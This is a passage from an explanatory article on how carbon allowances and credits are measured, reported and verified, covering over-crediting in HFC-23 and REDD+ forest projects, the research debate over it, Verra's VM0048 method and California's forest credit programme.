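# Measurement, reporting and verification failures in carbon markets

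## How an emission becomes a tradable number

Carbon markets are systems for trading greenhouse gas emissions by the tonne. Some trade permits to emit. Others trade certificates for emissions that somebody claims to have prevented, or for gas that somebody has removed from the air. The common unit is a tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which is the amount of a greenhouse gas that would warm the climate as much as one tonne of CO2, usually over a century. Governments set up these markets to make polluters pay for their emissions and look for the cheapest cuts first. Companies also buy certificates voluntarily, to support claims such as "carbon neutral".

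The buyer of a tonne in a carbon market receives a database entry representing gas that was either emitted or avoided. Neither buyer nor seller can weigh that gas as a grain merchant weighs a delivery, so all they know about it comes from measurement, reporting and verification (MRV), in which somebody produces an emissions figure, submits it, and has somebody else check it.

### Allowances and credits

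An allowance is a permit to emit one tonne. A government issues allowances under an emissions trading system, and every power station or factory in the system must report its emissions and hand in one allowance for each tonne. Plants that cut their emissions need fewer allowances and can sell the rest. In the textbook design, the government fixes the total number of allowances, the "cap", in advance. In about half of the systems now running, a plant's allowances depend instead on how much it produces, so the total can grow with output, according to *Emissions Trading Worldwide* (2026), the annual survey by the International Carbon Action Partnership (ICAP), a forum of governments. China's national system, the largest, is one of these.

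A carbon credit is a certificate for one tonne avoided or removed. The seller is a project developer, such as a company that protects a forest or hands out stoves. The buyer may be a firm with a voluntary climate goal, or a plant in an allowance system whose rules accept credits as a substitute. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, explain that this substitution assumes a credit and an allowance are equivalent for the atmosphere. A plant that hands in a credit emits one tonne more than the cap would allow. Total emissions stay the same if the project really cut a tonne elsewhere. Otherwise they rise by a tonne, even though the accounts still balance.

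The plant's report gives a quantity that a good enough instrument in the chimney could measure. The developer's report gives the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the project. What would have happened, the counterfactual, cannot be measured, so crediting methods use an estimate called the baseline. Many of the problems in credit markets start with this estimate. West, Alford-Jones and colleagues (2025) describe the incentive for forest projects in *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation*, writing that a project can claim more credits the more "catastrophic" its baseline is.

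A credited reduction also has to be additional, meaning that it would not have happened without the money from selling the credit. If a factory's owner was going to replace an old boiler next year anyway, the meters may correctly record the fall in fuel use, but the credits represent no additional reduction because the baseline should have included the new boiler. Munnings and colleagues distinguish two routes to this error. In moral hazard, a developer raises emissions during the years that set the baseline. In adverse selection, the developers who sign up tend to be those who know that their emissions would be low anyway, while the rule-makers do not.

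A project can also cause leakage, which means it pushes emissions somewhere else. Loggers shut out of one forest may move to another nearby, or a shortage of timber may raise prices and increase logging in another country. West and colleagues cite a review of 75 projects against deforestation, whose developers deducted an average of 2.6% for displaced activity and 4.4% for market effects. They also cite a separate study in which leakage in the forest sector averaged 39.6%, with estimates ranging from −10% to 100%. With a range that wide, nobody knows the right figure, but a total deduction of 7% looks optimistic.

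### From reading to registry

The basic calculation is the same in both markets:

emissions = activity × emission factor

Activity is something countable, such as tonnes of coal burned, and the emission factor is the amount of gas assumed per unit of activity. A power station that burns 1 million tonnes of coal a year, at 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of coal, emits 2 million tonnes and owes 2 million allowances. If its laboratory understates the carbon in the coal by 5%, the station owes 100,000 fewer. At nearly $21 a tonne, the average carbon price in the World Bank's *Direct Carbon Pricing Covers Nearly One Third of Global Emissions* (2026), that saves the owner about $2 million.

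A credit needs the calculation twice, once for the baseline and once for the world as it is:

credits = baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage

Suppose a developer gives efficient stoves to 10,000 households that cook on open fires. Before the project starts, interviewers ask a sample of families how much wood they burn and get an average of 4 tonnes a year. A year later, a second survey, or scales in some of the kitchens, gives 2 tonnes. The calculation uses these figures and assumes that the families would have kept burning 4 tonnes without the new stoves. Multiplying the wood burned by all the households by an emission factor of 1.5 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of wood gives 60,000 tonnes for the baseline and 30,000 for the project. The developer subtracts 1,500 tonnes for leakage from the 30,000-tonne difference and claims 28,500 credits.

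The developer puts the claim in a monitoring report, with a signed statement that it is accurate. A verifier, an outside firm, reads the report, may visit some villages, and confirms or corrects the figure. The registry, a body such as Verra or Gold Standard that writes the crediting rules, then issues the credits and records who owns them. When a buyer uses a credit, the registry retires it so that nobody can sell it again. The *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2024) describes much the same sequence. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, filed it in a fraud case against the founder of a stove company. According to the complaint, registries rely largely on what the developer submits, and some of what the verifier sends them also came from the developer.

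Raising the baseline from 4 tonnes of wood per household to 5, with everything else unchanged, increases baseline emissions by a quarter, to 75,000 tonnes, but increases credits by more than half, to 43,500. Credits are the difference between two large numbers, so an error in either number becomes a larger percentage error in the credits. The smaller the true saving, the larger that percentage error is. The coal plant's errors are not magnified this way, so if it understates its emissions by 5%, it understates what it owes by 5%.

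### False readings, lenient rules and failed checks

Three kinds of failure can affect the same batch of credits, and they need different remedies. An interviewer may record that a family uses its new stove when the family has in fact sold it. That is a false reading, and if the interviewer did it on purpose, it is fraud. Even if every interview is honest, the rules may allow the developer to assume 5 tonnes of wood where careful weighing would have found 4. This assumption is biased but permitted, so there is nobody to prosecute, and better scales won't correct the number unless the registry also changes the rule. Finally, the verifier may have had evidence of the problem and signed anyway, in which case the check did not work.

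The people in the chain have little reason to look for errors. A developer earns more from a larger number of credits, and a generous count also benefits the buyer by making credits cheaper. Buyers in most trades have an interest in catching a short delivery, but a buyer of carbon credits loses nothing from a nonexistent tonne until a journalist or a court investigates. The verifier could object, but the developer usually chooses and pays the verifier, and can choose a different one next year. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat found that auditors report differently when somebody else pays them. In an allowance market, the plant gains from a smaller number and also often hires its own verifier, but the government has a target to meet and therefore some reason to check.

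### The HFC-23 plants

The best-known early case comes from the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), the UN scheme under the Kyoto Protocol that let projects in developing countries sell credits to richer ones. Chemical plants that made HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics, were among the biggest sellers. Making HCFC-22 also produces an unwanted gas, HFC-23, at roughly 1.4 to 4% of output, and the CDM counted a tonne of it as 11,700 tonnes of CO2. Munnings and colleagues report that an incinerator that destroys practically all of the HFC-23 cost about $13.6 million to install and $35,000 a year to run, and they count 540 million credits for 19 such projects by July 2015.

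A plant that makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year at a waste rate of 3%, and burns all the HFC-23, earns 3.5 million credits a year. If its engineers cut that rate to 1.1%, it earns 1.3 million, so the owner loses more than 2 million credits a year by running a cleaner process. The CDM Meth Panel, the UN's own technical advisers, acknowledged in its *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"* that the credits could be worth more than the HCFC-22.

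The rule-writers had foreseen the danger and set two caps. A plant could claim credits only up to its highest annual output between 2000 and 2004, and only up to its lowest annual waste rate from those years, or 3% if that was lower. Operators ran their plants up to both limits. Campaigners reviewed 163 monitoring reports for Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a formal request to tighten the rules. They found that most plants ran at or just above the capped waste rate, although the rates had varied considerably before the credits. One plant produced a steady 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached the creditable amount, shut down in April 2008, and restarted on 1 May, the first day of its next crediting year. The Meth Panel counted twelve plants that stopped production on reaching the output cap.

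The strongest evidence comes from a plant at Changshu in China that used up its quota early and for a time could earn nothing from HFC-23. Over five months its waste rate averaged 1.1%, against a previous annual low of 1.64%, while its output of HCFC-22 stayed in the usual range. A Mexican plant's rate also dropped when its quota ran out. Two plants are a small sample, and the Meth Panel pointed out that the rate also varies with the plant's load and the age of the catalyst, but both plants' rates fell just when the waste gas stopped earning them money. None of this required false readings. Atmospheric measurements for the second half of the 2000s matched the cuts that the plants reported, so the plants did burn the gas. The bias came from assuming that they would have made as much of it without the credits.

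Lambert Schneider analysed the CDM plants systematically in a 2011 article in *Climate Policy* and later found a clearer test in Russia. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) describes four plants there that earned credits for burning HFC-23 and another waste gas, SF6, under the Kyoto mechanism for industrialised countries. Two of the three projects followed the CDM's caps until June 2011, then dropped them and backdated the change to January 2010. Waste gas rose sharply, mostly because the plants generated more of it per unit of product, not because they made more product. Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that the four plants received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66 to 79% of the credits issued for the periods without caps.

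The check also failed in Russia. In some periods the projects reported burning more HFC-23 than they had generated, which is impossible, and the verifier, Bureau Veritas Certification, did not detect this. The original project documents stated that some HFC-23 had gone to incinerators before the projects began, and Det Norske Veritas confirmed this. The revised documents stated that none had, and Bureau Veritas confirmed that instead.

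For the CDM itself, the size of the damage is disputed. Munnings and colleagues studied 12 of its projects and concluded that under-crediting nearly cancelled out the over-crediting. They reasoned that the baselines stayed fixed while the plants would probably have grown, so the plants destroyed a lot of gas for which they got no credit. This conclusion depends on the growth forecasts. Two of the three forecasts scale up old plants in line with developing countries as a whole. That total includes new factories, which the CDM excluded, so these forecasts probably overstate the old plants' growth and therefore the under-crediting. The third, for a single plant, has emissions rising by about a quarter over five years and then levelling off. We can't check the forecasts against measurements because all three describe a world without the CDM.

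Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, argued that even a perfect baseline would not have solved the problem. In Calel's model, a firm first decides whether to start production, and the CDM's Executive Board then decides whether to issue credits. For example, a factory might emit 100 units without an incinerator and 5 with one, while the firm's next-best investment would emit 2. The Board would prefer that the firm never started production. Once the factory is running, though, it will emit 100 units if the Board refuses credits and 5 if the Board grants them. The Board therefore grants them, and the firm starts production because it expects this. Emissions are then 5 units instead of 2, and whoever buys the 95 credits may emit 95 more.

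The real Board was somewhat tougher than the one in the model. It suspended the HFC-23 rules in 2010 and adopted stricter ones in November 2011, with a default waste rate of 1% (UNFCCC, *CDM EB 65 Press Highlights*, 2011). But a project kept its old rules until its crediting period came up for renewal, and by mid-2010 HFC-23 projects accounted for 52% of all the credits the CDM had issued. The European Union went further and barred companies in its trading system from using HFC-23 credits after April 2013.

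### The size of the two markets

ICAP counts 41 emissions trading systems in force in 2026. They cover 14 billion tonnes of CO2e, or 26% of global emissions, and raised $79 billion for governments in 2025. The World Bank, which also counts carbon taxes, puts coverage at just over 29% and revenue at $107 billion.

The market for credits is much smaller than the market for allowances. *Carbon Credits Come of Age in 2025*, by the financial data company MSCI, counts 294 million tonnes of new credits in 2025 across the 18 registries MSCI tracks, about 2% of the tonnage under allowance systems. *State of Carbon Credits 2025*, by Sylvera, a company that rates credits, puts final users' spending that year at $1.04 billion, for 168 million retired credits at an average price of $6.10. Retirements rose 3% that year by MSCI's count but fell 4.5% by Sylvera's, presumably because the two firms count different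 registries.

Down To Earth's *India among biggest new carbon markets* reports that most types of credit sold for $1 to $14, while those that airlines may use under the international aviation scheme sold for $15 to $22. Sylvera links nearly a quarter of 2025 retirements to compliance schemes like this one and expects compliance buyers to overtake voluntary buyers by 2027.

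## Tropical forest protection credits and inflated deforestation forecasts

The HFC-23 rules took each plant's baseline from its own past. Forest protection projects can't do this because they claim to prevent clearing that has mostly not begun, so their baselines have to be forecasts. These projects are called REDD+ (Reducing Emissions from Deforestation and forest Degradation). In 2021 they supplied about two-thirds of the 228 million land-use credits traded worldwide, according to *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023), which started much of the argument over them.

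### How a forecast became credits

The first REDD+ developers on Verra's registry chose a reference area of unprotected forest that supposedly faced the same threats as the project. They used satellite images to estimate how fast this area had lost forest in the years before the project, then used a model to project the loss forward. The resulting baseline was a prediction by the party that would sell the credits, and it usually stayed fixed for ten years. At each later check, the developer measured the forest lost inside the project and applied the usual credit formula, converting hectares into tonnes of CO2 with an estimate of the carbon stored in each hectare.

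The rules gave developers a lot of choice. Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, compare the four crediting methods that 44 of these projects used. Two of the methods, VM0006 and VM0015, required the reference area's exposure to the causes of deforestation to fall within 10% of the range found inside the project. VM0007 allowed 20%, and VM0009 set no similarity requirement. VM0007 and VM0015 also let developers project future deforestation from either a historical average or a trend line.

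Suppose a reference area of 100,000 hectares lost 400, 500, 600, 700 and 800 hectares in five successive years. A developer who uses the average of these figures would forecast a loss of 600 hectares a year. Fitting a straight line to them instead gives a forecast of 900 hectares for the next year and 1,800 for the tenth, or an average of 1,350 a year over the decade. The rules allow both methods, although the second produces a baseline more than twice as high.

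### Comparing a project with similar forests

An outsider can test the claim after the period ends by looking at what happened to similar forests that had no project. The hard part is deciding which forests are similar, and researchers have two main ways of doing this.

One method matches small pieces of land. In PACT, the version that Swinfield and colleagues ran, each piece is a 0.09-hectare satellite pixel. For every sampled pixel in the project, a program finds candidates outside it in the same country and ecological region, with the same forest status when the project began and five and ten years earlier. Candidates must also lie at least 5 km from any REDD+ project, to limit the effect of leakage on the comparison. The program then selects the candidate most similar in elevation, slope, surrounding forest cover and travel time to a town with a health clinic, a proxy for access to markets.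 It repeats the search 100 times with different samples and discards any sample that still differs noticeably from the project. Finally, it measures how much forest the two groups of pixels lost after the start date.

The other method, synthetic control, treats the project as a single unit. Economists designed it to study the effects of state policies, because a state such as California has no exact match to compare it with. The researchers assemble a pool of unprotected areas and search for a weighted mix whose deforestation tracked the project's in the years before the project began. If the mix is 50% area A, 30% area B and 20% area C, and these areas go on to lose 600, 400 and 200 hectares, the synthetic control loses 460 hectares. A project that lost 300 hectares over the same years has then avoided losing 160.

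Both methods choose the comparison land using information from before the project but measure forest loss there afterwards. If the government cracks down on illegal clearing, or the price of beef collapses, the comparison land is affected too, while a ten-year forecast does not change.

### From the Brazilian Amazon to the newspapers

In 2020, the ecologist Thales West and three co-authors published a synthetic-control study of REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon and concluded that the projects had overstated their reductions. At least part of the overstatement had a fairly innocent explanation. Brazil's government cut deforestation sharply between 2004 and 2012, but the developers had based their forecasts on the high rates from before 2004, so forest that public policy had saved appeared to have been saved by the projects.

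West and colleagues then studied 27 projects in Peru, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania, Zambia and Cambodia, where national deforestation had not fallen as much as in Brazil. After they discarded sites without a good enough match, 26 sites remained, and six of these showed some evidence of reduced deforestation. For the 18 projects whose credits they could compare, developers had expected up to 89 million credits by 2020, but deforestation in the synthetic controls justified 5.5 million, or 6.2%. By November 2021 these projects had issued 62 million credits, and buyers had used 14.6 million of them to offset emissions, nearly three times the number justified by this estimate.

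West and colleagues offer several possible reasons: honest but alarmist forecasts, baselines left unchanged for ten years, and deliberate inflation. Their comparison can't distinguish between these. They also discuss a more favourable 2022 study by Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño and others, which compared matched pixels around the world. It found that REDD+ projects lost 0.2% of their forest a year, against 0.4% in the matched land. Halving deforestation is a real achievement, though well short of what the developers had claimed.

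In January 2023 the Guardian, the German weekly Die Zeit and the non-profit newsroom SourceMaterial published a joint investigation that drew on this research. The Guardian's headline called more than 90% of the biggest certifier's rainforest offsets "worthless". That figure is consistent with West and colleagues' results, which found no support for 94% of the expected credits. But "worthless" overstates the evidence, since several projects had slowed deforestation and would have deserved some of their credits.

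Verra, the certifier, responded that March with a technical review of the studies and the Guardian's coverage. According to Swinfield and colleagues, it argued that the independent estimates differed from one another because the researchers used different methods. In November it released a new crediting method, VM0048, to replace the old ones. Buyers had meanwhile lost confidence, and Swinfield and colleagues report that the controversy contributed to a fall of more than $1.1 billion in the value of the voluntary carbon market in 2023.

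### Six evaluations of 44 projects

Verra's objection was reasonable when there were only a few studies. Answering it required evaluating more projects and comparing the evaluations, which researchers have since done.

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, applied synthetic controls to 52 projects in 12 countries. They found that 19% of the projects met their reported emissions targets. Their estimates supported 13.2% of the tradable credits, about double the share in West's study. They also found stronger results in Africa, where West and colleagues had found no avoided deforestation in any of the three countries they studied. Disagreements like this are a reason to trust the overall totals in such studies more than the results for any one region or project.

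Swinfield and colleagues combined six evaluations: the two by West, the one by Tang, two by Guizar-Coutiño and their own. Together these cover 44 projects, or 45% of those producing credits by 2020. For each project, they averaged the available estimates of avoided deforestation and compared the average with the figure used to issue the project's credits.

By this measure, 36 of the 44 projects reduced deforestation. The reduction was statistically significant for 12 of them, though significance is hard to reach with only a handful of estimates per project. The other eight projects lost more forest than their comparison land, but the difference was significant for only one. Developers of 32 projects had claimed significantly larger reductions than the independent estimates supported. Developers of two projects in Madagascar and one in Peru had claimed smaller reductions than the projects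 achieved.

The size of the excess depends on the averaging method. Swinfield and colleagues calculate an over-crediting ratio by dividing the hectares each project claimed to save by an independent estimate of the hectares it saved. The mean ratio across projects is 4.1 (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 7.0). Dividing the total hectares claimed by the total estimated to have been saved gives a ratio of 10.7 (interval 5.4 to 26.5).

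The mean ratio gives every project the same weight and leaves out the eight projects that lost more forest than their comparison land, because a ratio makes no sense for them. The aggregate ratio includes those eight and gives most weight to the largest claims. For example, two small projects might claim 100 and 200 hectares and each save half its claim, while a large one claims 10,000 and saves 500. Their ratios of claimed to saved hectares are 2, 2 and 20, so the mean is 8. Together they claimed 10,300 hectares and saved 650, so the aggregate ratio is 15.8. Adding a project that claimed 1,000 hectares and lost 100 more than its comparison land leaves the mean at 8 but raises the aggregate to 20.5.

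In the real data, too, the ratio falls from 10.7 to about 4.0 when the nine biggest issuers are excluded. A buyer who picked a project at random would have done much better than one who picked a credit at random. The dependence on a few large projects also explains why the interval around 10.7 is so wide, but even at its lower end, more than four-fifths of the credited hectares had no support. Both ratios are based on hectares, so they leave out any error in the carbon stored per hectare, which is harder to measure from space than clearing is.

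The finding that most projects did some good matters when deciding what to do about them. Julia Jones, a co-author, says in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* that "'bad credits' do not necessarily mean 'bad projects'". If a project saved 1,000 hectares but sold credits for 4,000, the harm comes from buyers who used the credits for the other 3,000 to justify emitting carbon.

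### Easier forests and steeper forecasts

Swinfield and colleagues then looked for the source of the excess, starting with the reference areas. Their example is project 958 in Peru, whose reference area was right next to it. Travel to a town with a clinic took an average of 25.5 hours from the project and 13.8 hours from the reference area. Forest covered 95% of the project when its evaluation period began in 2010, and 78% of the reference area when its own period began in 2001. Land that is easier to reach and already partly cleared is likely to lose more forest.

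To compare such gaps across projects, researchers divide the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the values, and treat results above 0.25 or below −0.25 as a real mismatch. Project 958's reference area scored −1.02 on remoteness and −0.58 on forest cover. The matching program chose pixels scattered across much of Peru that were almost identical to the project. On the characteristics that the researchers could measure, the neighbouring land was therefore a worse comparison than land hundreds of kilometres away.

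Only 17 projects had published a usable map of their reference area. These areas were on average easier to reach and less forested than the projects, and 82% of them included places more accessible than the most accessible spot in the project. Past deforestation rates did not differ significantly. The median reference area lost 0.69% of its forest a year, compared with 0.41% for the matched land.

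A difference of this size has a large effect on credits. If a project has 100,000 hectares of forest and loses 0.26% a year, it loses 260 hectares. A baseline of 0.69% lets the developer claim 690 − 260 = 430 hectares of avoided deforestation a year, while a baseline of 0.41% allows 410 − 260 = 150 hectares. At an assumed 300 tonnes of CO2 per hectare, that is 129,000 credits a year instead of 45,000. The higher baseline is 1.7 times the lower one but yields nearly three times as many credits, so the proportional error is larger in the credits than in the baseline, as in the stove example.

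The three rates are medians across projects and don't describe any single project. The 0.26% covers 36 project areas, and the other two cover the 17 projects with maps. The gap between 0.69% and 0.41% is not statistically significant (p = 0.11), so it could be due to chance. Swinfield and colleagues also measured the reference areas in the period before each project, as the developers had, but measured the matched land during the project. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a change over time rather than a badly chosen reference area.

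The forecasting models seem to have mattered at least as much. For the same 17 projects, the developers' certified figures put avoided deforestation at a median of 0.95% of the forest a year, and the matched pixels put it at 0.18%. Swinfield and colleagues went from one figure to the other by swapping in the developers' inputs one at a time:

| Inputs to the calculation | Avoided deforestation (median, % a year) | Share of the total gap |
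|---|---|---|
| Matched pixels, independent forest map | 0.18 | |
| Developers' own figures for loss inside the project | 0.20 | +2% |
| Developers' reference areas instead of matched pixels | 0.64 | +57% |
| Reference-area losses scaled to the developers' own maps | 0.35 | −37% |
| Developers' forecasts, as certified | 0.95 | +78% |

The fourth row rests on a guess, because developers did not report how much forest their reference areas had lost. Swinfield and colleagues assumed that the developers' maps would show 58% of the clearing that the independent map shows, the typical proportion inside the projects. They then attributed the remaining 78% of the gap to the models. Without the guess, the models' share is about 40%. The sample is small and most of the individual steps are not statistically significant, so it is safer to say that both the reference areas and the models contributed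 than to put a percentage on either.

There is other evidence that developers chose models for their own benefit. A 2024 study by West and others, cited by Swinfield and colleagues, found that developers tended to select the approved methods that gave higher estimates. Swinfield and colleagues extended this analysis and found that for most projects, another approved method, or the same one with different settings, could have given a more credible figure. For four projects, VM0006 produced estimates that did not differ significantly from the independent ones. So the rules allowed credible baselines but didn't require them, and both the developer and the registry earned more from higher ones.

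### The case against the evaluations

The most detailed criticism of this research is *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues, 2023), a rebuttal of West's 2023 study. Mitchard and colleagues wanted *Science* to retract the version it had published, which covered 24 projects, or demand heavy revision. Five of the rebuttal's eleven authors, including Edward Mitchard, declared that they worked for Space Intelligence, a company that sells data for identifying and monitoring such projects. Another was an unpaid member of an advisory group at Verra. Others worked at Conservation International, at CTrees (a group that maps forest carbon), at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and at universities in Edinburgh and Lugano. These ties are a reason to read the rebuttal carefully, but several of its points are good.

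Its central argument concerns the forest map. West and colleagues used Global Forest Change, a worldwide satellite map whose makers warn users against calculating areas by counting its pixels. Suppose that such a map detects a share R<sub>d</sub> of the real clearing and wrongly marks a share R<sub>f</sub> of the standing forest as cleared. A site of area A that has really lost D hectares then appears to have lost

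R<sub>d</sub> × D + R<sub>f</sub> × (A − D)

If the project and its comparison land have the same area and the same error rates, subtracting one from the other gives

apparent saving = (R<sub>d</sub> − R<sub>f</sub>) × true saving

The map therefore understates every saving, even though its error rates are the same at both sites. In the dry woodlands of southern Africa, field plots and radar suggest that R<sub>d</sub> is 0.19 and R<sub>f</sub> is 0.08. Suppose a project there and its comparison land each cover 100,000 hectares. If the comparison land loses 5,000 hectares, the map shows a loss of 8,550. If the project loses 1,000, the map shows 8,110. The true saving is 4,000 hectares, but the map shows only 440 and so misses 89% of it. Three of the six countries in West's study lie wholly or partly in this region, and those are the three where the study found no saving.

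But the effect is much weaker in wet forest. Mitchard and colleagues use the map-makers' own error rates for the wet tropics, 0.83 and 0.002, and calculate that the savings would be understated by 17%. If every evaluation in Swinfield's synthesis had understated the savings by this much, correcting them would lower the aggregate ratio from 10.7 to about 9.

Mitchard and colleagues also criticize the comparison sites. West and colleagues chose them from anywhere in a project's country, which in Peru and Colombia paired some projects with land on the other side of the Andes. For one project in Congolese rainforest, three of the four comparison sites were in savanna. That entire project was a logging concession where the developer aimed to prevent logging from starting, but none of the comparison sites contained any concession land. The matching also left out distance to roads, which a review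 of the field ranks as the most important driver of deforestation.

A synthetic control should keep tracking the project's deforestation in the later pre-project years, which researchers hold back as a test. West and colleagues accepted a gap of up to 0.5% of the project's area. But about a third of the project areas had lost less than 0.5% of their forest in the whole pre-project period, so a control could pass with an error larger than the entire loss. When Mitchard and colleagues applied two tests from the synthetic-control literature, 24 of 30 project areas failed at least one. The results also depended on how West and colleagues chose candidate control sites. They had kept only sites with similar deforestation in the surrounding land, and without this filter, the result reversed for seven project areas. One Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its control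 to 2,500 hectares more.

Finally, the rebuttal identifies two calculation errors. West and colleagues compared the supported credits with the number developers had forecast, not the smaller number Verra issued. They also added clearing from before the projects began to the baselines, which lowered the carbon per hectare. Correcting both errors raises the supported share from 6.1% to 9.8%, which Mitchard and colleagues concede is "still far from 100%". The corrections matter more for single projects. For Peru's project 958, they raise the supported share from 76% to more than 100%, so the developer with the conspicuously easier reference area may have earned all of its credits.

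### The replies

The objections to the comparison sites seriously weaken West's conclusions about individual projects. They weaken the later work less, because Mitchard and colleagues recommend pixel matching as a better approach, and three of the six evaluations in Swinfield's synthesis match pixels or small plots.

The most common objection about maps is that worldwide ones miss clearing that the developers' own, locally tuned maps would catch. Swinfield and colleagues tested this by comparing the developers' figures for 36 project areas with a European Union map of tropical moist forests. The EU map showed more clearing, with a median of 0.26% a year against 0.17%, and the difference was significant. It was no longer significant when they also counted already degraded forest as forest, and counted only lasting clearing as a loss.

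This rules out missed clearing inside the projects, but it doesn't fully address the error described by the formula. False alarms both raise the apparent loss and shrink the apparent saving. In the woodland example above, the map shows eight times too much clearing in the project, yet most of what the project saved doesn't appear on it. Swinfield and colleagues also tested a different map from the one the rebuttal criticizes, and they could not test reference areas because developers rarely report clearing there. The size of the error required is a better reason to doubt that maps are the main problem. For map errors alone to produce a tenfold excess, R<sub>d</sub> − R<sub>f</sub> would have to be around 0.1 for most of the credited forest. It is that low in dry woodland, but about eight times higher in wet forest.

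Verifiers of REDD+ credits have also objected that a developer may choose a site because of a local threat that no dataset records, such as a planned road or a new group of settlers. The matched land would then be safer than the project land, and the evaluation would understate how much forest the project saved. In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 44 projects to examine how strong such a hidden threat would have to be to explain the over-crediting. They concluded that hidden local causes are unlikely to account for it fully. According to Swinfield and colleagues, a hidden cause would need an effect several times that of the most influential cause in the data.

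Hidden threats could still explain part of the gap. Swinfield and colleagues name one plausible candidate, the value of the land. They approximate it with travel time to a clinic, but those data date from 2019, after most of the projects had started, and people don't always sell timber or cattle in towns with clinics. Leakage onto the comparison land would instead make the projects look better than they were.

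Six of the researchers behind the Swinfield study are founders or trustees of Canopy PACT, an initiative to bring scientific methods into nature-based credit markets. The research groups also overlap, since West co-authored the Swinfield study and Tom Swinfield co-authored Guizar-Coutiño's. Tang's team, which shares no authors with them, still found support for only 13.2% of the credits.

### VM0048

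Verra's replacement method, VM0048, no longer lets developers set their own baselines. Contractors hired by Verra map past deforestation, usually over a ten-year period, across a whole country, state or province. They use the average to predict future losses and distribute the total across the map according to risk, so forest close to a road, river or town gets a larger share than remote forest. Each project receives the share within its boundary, and the projects in a jurisdiction can't together claim to prevent more deforestation than the predicted total. Baselines now last six years instead of ten, according to *VM0048 after two years* (2026), a commentary by the carbon credit ratings firm Calyx Global.

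According to Verra's *Activity data availability*, outside reviewers check both the deforestation data and the risk map before developers can use them. Developers can study a free, coarser version of the map before paying a fee for the official figure for their land. Verra splits this fee with the contractors. It has chosen three contractors for the next maps, including Mitchard's company, Space Intelligence, and it credits CTrees and Clark University with leading work on the first two maps. Swinfield and colleagues consider the change a substantial improvement because the contractors have no direct stake in how many credits a project gets. The contractors probably do have a weak indirect stake, because a developer who sees a low baseline on the free map can back out without paying the fee.

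In May 2026, two and a half years after the method's release, final maps covered only nine jurisdictions: Peru, five Brazilian states, Colombia, Cambodia and one province of the Democratic Republic of Congo. Verra's *REDD projects in many major geographies now able to move ahead* explains that Tanzania, Kenya and Zambia have to wait because their sparse, dry forests are hard to map. Mitchard and colleagues had pointed out the same weakness in West's data.

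Existing projects can also delay adopting the new rules. All 97 must switch at their first verification after the map for their area has been out for six months. Calyx Global found that some developers had asked for verification early enough to keep their old baselines for another round. Three of five projects seeking verification in Peru were going to use the new map, but probably none of four in the Brazilian states of Amazonas, Acre and Rondônia were. In April 2026 the first credits under VM0048 were still pending.

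Calyx Global's preliminary analysis of 15 established Brazilian projects suggests that they would receive about 40% fewer credits on average. Almost half could lose 50% or more, and some could lose 90% or more. Even after a 40% cut, a project that had claimed four times what it saved would still be claiming 2.4 times what it saved. This comparison is rough because the Brazilian projects may have been better than average to begin with.

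Developers still choose the figure for carbon per hectare and measure the clearing inside their own projects, and Calyx Global lists both as possible sources of over-crediting. Swinfield and colleagues raise the more basic objection that VM0048 still relies on a forecast, which assumes that the causes of deforestation will stay the same even though roads, droughts, elections and commodity prices all change them. In jurisdictions without any programme, actual deforestation has differed from such forecasts by as much as 100%. A model also has to predict where within a jurisdiction the clearing will happen, and such spatial forecasts were among the features of the old methods that Swinfield and colleagues found unreliable.

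Random errors would roughly cancel out over many projects, but errors from adverse selection would not. Developers see the map before deciding whether to take part. Those who expect deforestation to fall, or who can see that the map overstates the danger to a particular forest, have the most to gain.

Swinfield and colleagues propose issuing credits only after the fact, by comparing each project with matched land over the same years. Developers would not know in advance how many credits to expect, which would make projects harder to finance. There would also be far fewer credits, at higher prices. West and colleagues warn that someone could cheat by damaging the comparison forest, and that a long-running project may run out of suitable land for comparison.

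Basing the baselines on observed losses would not have to delay credits, because developers already wait for satellite images of their own forest before claiming them. Verra's final data for Pará and Mato Grosso became available in June 2025, for baselines covering 2019 to 2024. By then the actual losses in both states' unprotected forests had been recorded, but the baselines used the average for 2009 to 2018. Verra has begun to accept comparisons with observed control land in its methods for planting trees and for managing existing forests better.

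## Forest growth credits in California and Australia

Under VM0048, Verra's contractors set the baseline instead of the developer. This removes the developer's temptation to inflate it, but the baseline can still be wrong. In California's forest credit programme, the government has supplied the key baseline figure since 2011, and surveyors measure the trees on the ground, yet the programme still appears to have issued tens of millions of excess credits.

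Companies in California's allowance market can use the credits to cover a few per cent of their emissions. Most of the credits go to "improved forest management" projects, in which owners of existing forests, from Maine to Alaska, commit to keeping more carbon in their trees than ordinary logging would leave, for example by waiting longer between harvests.

### Credits for being above average

The owner first measures the carbon on the land, then models how the forest would grow and be logged over 100 years without credits, and averages the carbon over that period. The owner receives the difference between the two figures as "upfront credits" after the first reporting period. The owner can model any logging that would be legal and profitable, but the 100-year average can't fall below "common practice", the average carbon per acre in that category of forest across the region. The regulator,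 the California Air Resources Board (CARB), calculates this minimum from the US Forest Service's sample plots.

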